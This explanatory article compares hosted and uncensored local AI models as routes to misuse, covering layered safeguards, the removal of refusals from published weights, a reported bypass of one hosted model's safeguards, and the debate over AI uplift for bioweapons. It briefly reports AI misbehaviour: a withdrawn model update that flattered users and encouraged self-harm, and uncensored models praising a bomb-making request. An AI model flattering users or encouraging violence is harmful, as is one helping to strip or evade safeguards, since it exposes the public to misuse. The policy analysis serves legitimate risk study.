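# Uncensored local AI models and hosted models as channels for misuse

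## Hosted models, local models and what "uncensored" means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reach the public in two ways. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and people use it through an account, an app or a programming interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. It is called a *local model* when someone runs it on hardware they control. Companies that host models train them to refuse some requests, monitor how customers use them and close the accounts of people who break the rules. An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model altered, or trained from the start, to refuse rarely or never. Researchers and governments disagree about how much danger such models add. Some expect them to put serious harm within reach of more people.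 Critics answer that libraries and textbooks have long offered the same help, or that the models will spread regardless and effort should go into defence.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026, opens with a question that popular chatbots usually refuse to answer, how to make explosives from household items. When a person types it into a hosted chatbot, it goes to the provider's data centre under that person's account, where a filter may block it. If the filter doesn't, the model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it to. If unusual phrasing gets past both, a second filter may block the answer before the person sees it. The provider may also keep a record of the exchange. Software checks these records for signs of misuse and can refer the account to a human reviewer, who can close the account and, in a serious enough case,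 alert the police.

When someone runs an uncensored model on a laptop, their prompts never leave the machine. Local models need no internet connection, as NPR points out, and their developers cannot see what anyone asks. The answers may well be wrong, because removing a model's refusals does not improve its knowledge of chemistry.

### Weights, downloads and rented machines

A language model turns text into numbers and uses billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights, at great expense. The trained model is then a file or set of files, so anyone with a copy has the model, and free, general-purpose programs can run it. The same weights hold both its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain questions about chemistry.

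Whether a given computer can run a model depends mostly on memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights fills about 54 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to half a byte each loses some quality but reduces this to about 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in November about running a model of that size, the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop. Running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

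A person without the hardware can rent it by the hour from a cloud company and copy the weights onto it. This counts as local use because the user still controls the model, although the cloud company has a record of the customer and can switch the machine off.

Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. Their developers withhold the training data and the training software, as Tse and colleagues explain. People can use or alter a model without either.

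### The layers around a hosted model

Trained refusal is the first layer of protection and the only one inside the model. According to NPR, large numbers of workers teach hosted models when and how to refuse requests. Clever phrasing sometimes gets around this training, which is one reason providers add other layers.

The next layer is filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's replies, and block exchanges that look like harmful hacking work. Anthropic deliberately set them to catch some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A blocked request goes to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

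Filters act within seconds, but slower kinds of detection need stored records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that staff can study attempts to get round the safeguards and shut them down. Records also let investigators piece together a campaign from many exchanges that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including espionage and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern biological research that might have helped someone develop weapons. In those cases, the company banned the accounts and passed its findings to government authorities and other AI labs, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological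 weapons*.

Most bans are more routine. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. It also closes accounts for breaching its commercial terms or its rules on which regions it serves, so the total does not measure the number of dangerous users.

Identity checks are stricter for access to a model's more sensitive abilities than for ordinary use. Individual applicants to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security researchers, go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check of the kind banks use, and since September 2026 members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members get more permissive models, though OpenAI still blocks activities such as credential theft and malware deployment.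 A provider can therefore relax refusals for people it has identified and continues to monitor. A local uncensored model also has relaxed refusals, but nobody identifies or monitors its users. The dispute is about this combination, *ungated access*.

Finally, providers report some users to authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079. Police can also request user data, which OpenAI discloses in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

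A Canadian case shows several of these layers acting in turn, with limited success. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described it in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack, and OpenAI closed it after human review. The reviewers did not see credible and imminent planning, which was then the test for telling the police, so OpenAI did not report the account. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting repeat offenders missed and the company found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI has since loosened the test and would refer the same account today, but a local model would have produced no account to flag.

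### What survives publication

Very few of these safeguards still work once the weights are released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can supply filters with an open-weight model, but users can trivially disable them. Identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of use all require control of the interface between the user and the model, which Tse and colleagues identify as precisely what a developer gives up on release. Without that control, the developer has no logs to search, accounts to ban or activity to report.

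When a model's weights are published, its trained refusals come with them, but people who have the weights can remove those refusals. Tse and colleagues describe a capable team releasing an altered copy, which ordinary users download instead of removing the refusals themselves.

Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to undo. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, and Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences for open-weight models, because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. A user can still supply the missing information from elsewhere. Results so far are also mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering sharply cut models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and another in which it did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models.

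"Uncensored" describes a model's readiness to answer, regardless of its competence. A small uncensored model may attempt any question in virology and get most of them wrong. The label also doesn't indicate the user's purpose. People who spoke to NPR mentioned cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks as legitimate reasons to want an uncensored model.

### Three channels

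Hosted uncensored models fall between mainstream chatbots and models run on a private laptop. A company runs an uncensored model on its own servers and sells access through a website or programming interface. The customer needs no special hardware and meets no refusals. Unlike a locally run model, the service has an operator, who may hold the customer's email address, a payment record and a log of every conversation. The operator could ban a customer or respond to a court order. It could also promise to keep no records, but customers would have little means of checking.

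| | Mainstream hosted model | Hosted uncensored model | Local uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | At the operator's choice | Only if the user installs them |
| Logs outside the user's control | Yes | At the operator's choice | None |
| Account bans | Yes | Possible | None |
| Identity checks | For some sensitive uses | Possible, if only through payment | None |
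| Reports to police | In some cases | Possible | None |

The local column describes a model running on the user's own machine. If the user rents a machine instead, the cloud company could demand identification or cancel the contract, but it would not normally read the conversations. The distinction between the two uncensored channels matters especially to investigators, because a hosted service may leave evidence with a third party, while a private computer leaves it only with the suspect.

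### Why publication cannot be undone

A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models. Outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as open weights and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn that release. A download site can delete its copy, which makes a model harder to find, but copies people have already downloaded still work and can be shared.

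Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer therefore has to exercise any control before release. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened a hosted version more widely, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Control over a hosted model can extend to shutting it off for all users, as happened in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, intended for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either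 model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The company complied but objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

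Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the government's wider arrangements for advanced models as licensing in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the administration's framework for such models voluntary "in name only". Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Whatever its legal status, this kind of pressure works on a company that can turn a model off.

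In Anthropic's own tests during the suspension, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, and reproduced its one demonstration of an attack. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models whose developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights. An order to Moonshot could have stopped the company's own service, but not the copies that other people had already downloaded. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework leaves open models outside its scope. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they are public.

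## The case that ungated access widens the pool of misusers

People who worry about uncensored models focus on the small number of people who have harmful intent, enough ability and access to a model that will help. Few people want to cause mass casualties, and most of those who do lack the skill. A capable AI model could supply part of that skill. Hosted models refuse to help some of the people who ask, but those people can get the help from an ungated model.

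### Motive and ability

Mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suggests in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that few people have both. Anyone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner might commit a school shooting but could hardly make a biological weapon. Amodei fears that powerful AI will give the loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He runs Anthropic, which sells hosted models that compete with open-weight ones.

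There have been exceptions to the idea that able people rarely want to kill. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, appears to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Many known terrorists are also fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea. Amodei answers that only skilled attackers succeed at difficult attacks, so the successful ones will be skilled even if most would-be attackers are not. He may well be right, but this is hard to check because people who gave up for lack of skill seldom leave a record.

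The help he has in mind is more like technical support than a reference book. A model would guide someone of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months and help them work out what went wrong. Critics doubt that this adds much to what libraries already offer.

Amodei was writing mainly about AI that people rent from companies, which can put filters around it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had already applied the worry to published weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They warned that malicious actors could disable a published model's safeguards and train it further for harmful work, and that running and adapting models required less and less expertise and computing power. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, similarly argues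 that open weights allow more people to build on existing capabilities for malicious ends, without oversight. It adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, so the concern is with highly motivated users.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argued that some fraction of humanity would choose any action, however reckless or self-defeating, and he used the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. The danger depends on the overlap between these people and those who have the means. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, giving a dozen people the means to make one would probably lead to no attacks, but giving 100 million people the means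 would produce about 100 attackers.

Total downloads are therefore a poor measure of danger. Nobody can infer users' intentions from the 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b. Another million could add no dangerous users, while a single altered copy that is easy to find and run might reach most of the people who would misuse the model.

### A formula for the overlap

The argument becomes easier to test when written as a product:

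**extra capable misusers = U × g × c × a**

Here *U* is the number of ill-intentioned people who could not do the harm alone but could with a model's help, and *g* is the share of them that hosted safeguards stop. *c* is the share of those stopped for whom a local model would be good enough, and *a* is the share of this last group who would actually find and run one.

In this invented example, 100 people want to do some particular harm. Five can do it unaided, and a capable model would enable ten more, so U is 10. If hosted safeguards stop eight of those ten (g = 0.8), the other two get help from a hosted model, which makes seven capable people. If local models are good enough to enable half of the eight who were stopped, and half of those four would find and run one, two more people become capable, for a total of nine.

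| Invented case | g | c | a | Capable people with hosted models only | Capable people once local models exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hosted safeguards, middling local models | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| Weak hosted safeguards, middling local models | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 13.5 |
| Strong hosted safeguards, local models that suit everyone | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |

When hosted safeguards are weak, more people are capable overall, but local models add only half a person to the total because hosted models had already helped nearly everyone. Someone who thinks hosted safeguards are useless therefore cannot consistently believe that uncensored local models add much danger. In the last case the total reaches 15, the same as if hosted models had no safeguards. The provider's filters and bans still work, but everyone they stop gets the same help elsewhere.

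More generally, hosted safeguards prevent U × g people from becoming capable, and local models undo a fraction c × a of that. If c and a are both 0.5, the fraction is a quarter. Because the terms multiply, one small term keeps the result small. If local models were good enough for only one in twenty of the people stopped by hosted safeguards, they would add less than half a person in the first case, even if everybody could run them.

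In practice the terms affect one another. Larger models can help more people but are harder to run, so raising c tends to lower a. Local models may also lower g. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, which is harder to do under a provider's monitoring. If g fell from 0.8 to 0.7 as a result, one more person in the example would get help directly from a hosted model, and the formula would not count that person.

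*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, models the chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic. It divides people into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each group it estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, and how many would try in a given year. In one scenario, where future AI systems coach users in laboratory work and planning, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent.

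An elevenfold rise in the number of capable people goes with a sevenfold rise in risk. Even in the scenario with AI help, Righetti assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million would try each year, regardless of training. The estimates rest heavily on judgement. The 90 per cent range for the annual probability runs from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent, though a panel of six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached a similar central estimate of 0.6 per cent. The scenario assumes no new safeguards. It therefore bears on U and on how many capable people would attack, but does not establish how much of the increase comes from ungated access.

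### The selection problem

People who can run a model on their own hardware may also be the ones who could do the harm without it. Suppose that 20 of the 100 ill-intentioned people in the example could run a local model, including all five who need no help but only one of the ten whom a model would make capable. Then a is about 0.1 for those ten, and in the first case of the table, local models would add 0.4 of a person instead of two.

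How much this matters depends on the harm. Someone who can set up a language model already has some of a hacker's skills but none of a virologist's. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, keeps the two kinds of skill apart. The taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill at using, running and altering AI models
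- prior knowledge of the harmful field, independent of anything AI provides
- organisation, from one person to an institution
- infrastructure, such as laboratories and computers
- money
- time horizon

Each attribute has four or five tiers. For technical sophistication, the lowest tier is people who type prompts into existing services. People in the second tier can run their own model, and those in the fourth can alter its weights. An attacker can score high on one attribute and low on another, and a label such as "moderately skilled" hides such differences.

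One of Zhang's two worked examples is a gang of five criminals who want money within a week. They can build software around AI models but know little about their targets. They fit the overlap argument well, since they could easily run a local model and it would supply the knowledge they lack. The other example is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and months to spare, who needs help with planning more than instruction. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, yet assigns the score for people who run their own models. That single tier determines whether the researcher could use a local model at all, so even a careful profile can leave this in doubt.

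The taxonomy also exposes a difficulty with U, because two developers could each report how much their model helps an attacker while assuming quite different attackers. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that the attackers they had in mind varied widely. Magic, a small developer, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" actors, and some did not describe an attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published nothing on the subject.

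Ready-made copies make the selection problem less severe. The framework by Tse and colleagues distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and ordinary users can rely on copies that the more skilled groups have altered. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. However, a model that runs on a $400 laptop is small and may be too weak to help the least skilled attackers, who need the most help.

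People who can run a model may also not choose to. Sceptics in terrorism research argue that terrorists favour tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and they expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do. Supporters of the overlap argument accept those criteria but draw the opposite conclusion, because they think an uncensored model on private hardware meets all of them and is also hard to detect. Money would rarely be an obstacle, at least for a small model. An analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, which Zhang uses to set the taxonomy's money tiers, found that nearly all fell in the tier below $50,000.

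The reply works better for small models than for large ones, because the most capable open-weight models are neither cheap nor simple to run. The reply gives good reason to expect that terrorists will try uncensored models, which bears on *a*. But it is not evidence that *U* is large, because a tool can suit terrorists' habits without making them any more able to carry out an attack.

### What experts gain

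The formula counts only people who become capable, so it leaves out the five in the example who already were. They may also gain a good deal, because a model can save them time and let them explore more options. Amodei thinks it might let experts cause harm on a larger scale. According to Zhang, experts who tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on biological research found it a useful "force multiplier" but incapable of truly novel insights.

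If a local model let each of the five make twice as many attempts, the effect would equal that of five newly capable people, more than the two that the formula adds in the first case. Secrecy matters to experts too. A skilled attacker might persuade a hosted model not to refuse but still fear the account records, and running a model on a private machine would avoid leaving such records with anyone else.

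If the people best able to run local models are already dangerous, ungated access adds few new misusers but helps the people most likely to succeed. Tse and colleagues expect something similar at the frontier, because the largest models are demanding to run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. These actors also have alternatives, such as hiring specialists, so a model may help them less than its abilities suggest.

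Whether a few strong attackers or many weak ones pose the greater danger depends partly on how many steps an attack takes. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, models an attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete. In this model, powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to be the culprits, because weak actors almost always fail at some step. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

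Arithmetic with invented figures again shows why. Suppose a strong actor succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 50 per cent, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. In a ten-step attack, the strong actor succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and each weak one about once in a thousand attempts, so the strong actor is about six times as likely to be behind a success as the hundred weak ones together. If the attack has only three steps, the hundred weak actors can expect about 12 successes in total, against fewer than one for the strong actor. An AI model that takes over whole steps would therefore shift the danger towards weak actors, consistent with the overlap argument, while one that only makes every step a little quicker would mostly help those who could already finish.

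### Whether intent stays fixed

People who are able to carry out an attack may not choose to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asks whether a typical American mass shooter, a man in his thirties without special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he could. Amodei considers this doubt the best objection to his own argument. A pathogen might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't satisfy fantasies of military-style violence. The work would also take months of patience. Amodei notes that styles of murder seem to spread by imitation, since serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain it.

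Amodei still regards this as weak protection, because motives and fashions change and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will spend a long time preparing. Zhang cites data on 272 American terrorism cases that support the point about patience. In at least a quarter of them, planning took more than about three months. But those cases involved terrorists, so they provide little evidence about the disturbed loners at the centre of Amodei's argument. He thinks biological attacks probably won't occur as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries that a rare motive has to appear only once among millions of people over several years.

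Some people reject the premise that such motives are rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the scarcity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits and holds that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The historical record fits both views equally well, because if almost nobody has been able to carry out such an attack, the lack of attacks is weak evidence about how many people wanted to.

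The formula also treats the number of people with harmful intent as fixed at 100, but a model might add to it. Samuel Hunter directs academic research at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. He told NPR that he worries less about the information uncensored models provide than about the way they encourage users. Some of them respond enthusiastically to a request about explosives, with lines such as "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". He fears that a model might lead someone with no other social connections further towards violence.

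If encouragement led ten more people to want to do harm, and they resembled the first hundred, every total in the table would rise by a tenth. Encouragement could also make people who already have the intent more likely to act on it. Righetti allows for such a change by doubling the yearly rate at which people without a biology doctorate would attempt an attack in the scenario with AI help. The doubling is an assumption, and Hunter was describing how the models behave, so it remains unclear how often such replies change what people do.

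Hosted models can also encourage people. Parents have accused popular chatbots of urging their children to harm themselves, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI could replace that version for everyone, whereas users of an uncensored local model could keep running it even if its author published a less eager version.

### A lower threshold for published weights

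Many AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold back a release. Tse and colleagues conclude that these thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, a recommendation that would constrain Z.AI's own releases. Publishing a model's weights widens the set of possible attackers because it gives all four of their groups access at once, and the developer can't choose which to exclude. Developers also have to evaluate published weights by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of them through further training, whereas they can evaluate a hosted model as the provider runs it, with its filters on.

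Under the formula, the threshold for publishing a model's weights should be lower than for hosting it only when more people could run the published model than could get past the hosted one's safeguards. Suppose a society will tolerate two additional capable misusers from a new model, ignoring all other models. A provider that hosts the model and stops 80 per cent of misusers can let U rise to 10, since two of the ten will get through. If the developer publishes the weights instead and half of the people in U can find and run a copy, U can be no higher than 4. But if the model is so large that only a tenth of them could run it, the limit is 20, and the threshold for publication would be higher than for hosting.

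For the largest models, that condition may not hold at release because they require so much hardware. It could hold later, as computers become cheaper and others produce smaller versions or sell access to uncensored copies. Since nobody can recall the weights, a developer has to base the threshold on how many people will eventually be able to use them.

Tse and colleagues qualify their conclusion by saying that a model adds little risk, whatever its threshold, if it only reproduces abilities already available cheaply elsewhere. They also think thresholds for open models might rise over time if the many people who examine them find and report dangers that a single company would miss. Hosted models are less tightly controlled than the comparison implies, because some providers let customers train them further, and that training can override their refusals.

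## The case that libraries and textbooks already offer as much

The overlap argument holds only if *U*, the number of ill-intentioned people who would become capable of causing harm with a model's help, is more than a handful. Sceptics think *U* is close to zero for most serious harms, because dangerous facts have been in print for decades and anyone who lacked only information has already had the chance to get it. If they are right, the other terms in the formula hardly matter.

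Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free program that removes refusals from open-weight models, takes roughly this view. He told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, like a search engine. By his account, criminals use models because models are tools with many uses.

The information is available. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked for a study of how freely bomb-making instructions circulated. The US Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications largely devoted to such subjects in a cursory search of the Library of Congress, and more than 110 texts on a single website. Underground presses had published some of the books, but others were manuals for soldiers, farmers and road engineers. A suspect in a Kansas bombing case admitted building the device from details in a *Reader's Digest* article about a murder.

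American law left nearly all of this material available. Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that a statute adopted in 1999 punishes people who distribute such information intending it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that a recipient intends to use it for one. The legal section of the US Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) attributes such limits to the First Amendment, which protects most publication of lawfully obtained facts, even when the publisher can foresee that some readers will misuse them. A sceptic can fairly ask why model weights should be treated more harshly than a chemistry textbook.

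### Skill, materials and nerve

Sceptics argue that instructions are easy to get, and that few people carry out elaborate attacks because most lack the skill, materials or nerve. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* says that for someone who wanted to build a biological weapon, "finding instructions isn't the hard part", since published protocols cover most of the techniques. The reader of a protocol still lacks tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher and that is hard to convey in writing.

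The best-known version of this argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller remembered Eugene Wigner advising him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, a story MacKenzie and Spinardi retold in The Independent. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

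A nuclear weapon also requires materials and other resources that neither a library nor an AI model on a laptop supplies. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project, and acknowledges that the list is incomplete.

An American experiment in the 1960s tested whether people with scientific training but no experience of weapons could design an atomic bomb from the open literature. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts that the Livermore laboratory picked three postdoctoral physicists because they had little knowledge of the subject, and allowed them only unclassified sources. They produced a design, which counts against the idea that designing a weapon requires training under people who have done it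 before. But the three had doctorates, and they never had to obtain the materials or build anything.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is the main advocate of the tacit-knowledge argument as applied to biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on the Soviet anthrax and smallpox programmes. A Russian institute designed both weapons and sent the production plants extensive protocols and samples, yet the plants' staff could not make the weapons on their own. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, it took five years to produce anthrax. The local staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing.

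Those staff were professionals with full instructions and state support, so an amateur with a recipe seems poorly placed to succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that teams hold knowledge no single member has, and that because covert groups have to hide, they tend to organise in ways that hinder learning. Turning an agent into a weapon also requires processing, production in quantity and dissemination. Each takes different skills, and a project can fail at any of them.

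The visitors to Stepnogorsk, however, could answer questions, which a written protocol cannot do. They could also watch their colleagues work and correct problems nobody had thought to ask about. A good enough model might replace the part of that help they could have given by telephone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this part is limited, because some skill is unconscious and people pass it on over long periods of shared work without noticing. But the Soviet programmes were trying to mass-produce weapons for a state, and a small group with more modest aims might not face all the same difficulties.

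### Putting skill into words

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb in 2011 without formal expertise. They also asked three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. These conversations show what a model can describe, but not whether a beginner could follow it.

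The Norwegian case supports both sides. A determined amateur learned difficult chemistry without a teacher, which weakens the claim about tacit knowledge. But he did it years before chatbots could help him, which fits the view that libraries are enough.

Developers have tried to test for this kind of knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test, made with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, of multiple-choice troubleshooting questions that only people who have tried a protocol themselves should be able to answer. Every model tested beat 63 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Some of this supposedly unwritten knowledge must therefore exist in text, or models can infer it. Still, a written test can contain only what someone has managed to write down, so it misses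 the unconscious skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a way to extract more of it, in which a model learns patterns from experts' decisions and turns them into steps that novices can use. The method needs records of experts at work, which weapons programmes are unlikely to supply.

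Sceptics say that capable attackers are rare, despite the available books, because books don't convey the necessary skill. By their own reasoning, a tool that conveyed even part of that skill would offer something libraries cannot. Their claim that libraries already offer as much therefore holds only to the extent that models, like books, supply little beyond facts.

### What earlier open information did

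Many past offenders owned manuals containing dangerous information, but there is very little historical evidence on whether publishing those manuals changed the number of offenders.

The US Department of Justice collected many cases in which suspects had bomb-making literature. Investigators found a manual in the home of Walter Leroy Moody, who murdered a federal judge with a bomb, and found others in the possession of people connected with the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of 30 bombings and four attempted bombings found literature that suspects had taken from the internet. The FBI counted 9,751 bombings from 1990 to 1995 alone, according to figures reproduced by the National Academies. Online texts appeared in a tiny share of known cases, although few homes were online for most of that period and the count of 34 cases leaves out printed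 manuals.

Owning a manual does not show that it made the difference, but two cases come closer to showing this. Four members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned to make the poison ricin from a mail-order pamphlet, and were still choosing targets when the FBI arrested them. In Oklahoma in 1995, three people who wanted to destroy the offices of a civil rights organisation began building a bomb from a published recipe before the FBI arrested them. Both groups had the intent and seem to have taken their method from print, so manuals can probably add to *U*. It is unknown whether the groups would otherwise have found another method or given up.

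The national figures are also inconclusive. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Justice Department had "no empirical data" on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. In 1995, as the internet spread, incidents of all kinds, including attempts, fell from 3,163 to 2,577. Either side could cite the change that suits it, but neither change isolates the effect of access to information from that of everything else that changed.

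In 1979, the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to block an article about the hydrogen bomb. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. The Progressive* describes the ruling as one of the few in American history to prevent a story's publication. The weapons scientist Hans Bethe gave an affidavit in favour of censorship, while Ray Kidder, a bomb designer at Livermore, became the star witness for the defence, according to Morland, the article's author, in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. The government dropped the case after about six months, and The Progressive ran the article in its November issue.

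The article did not lead to a hydrogen bomb. It described concepts but not the engineering, and no authority has since said that it gave the secret away, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *H-Bomb “Secret” Explodes* notes. As of 1997, the Justice Department knew of no one who had built a device with a nuclear yield from published information. It knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to detonate one, roughly half of them accompanied by sketches or phrases from public sources. Publication may therefore have helped hoaxers sound convincing, but apparently no one became able to carry out the threat. This is what sceptics predict, but we can learn little from it about harms whose materials are easy to buy.

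In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The murderer had used the book, but a client had hired him for the killings. A district court ruled for the publisher in 1996, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997. The case concerned the publisher's liability, which does not depend on whether such books lead to more murders overall.

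### Library, search engine and model

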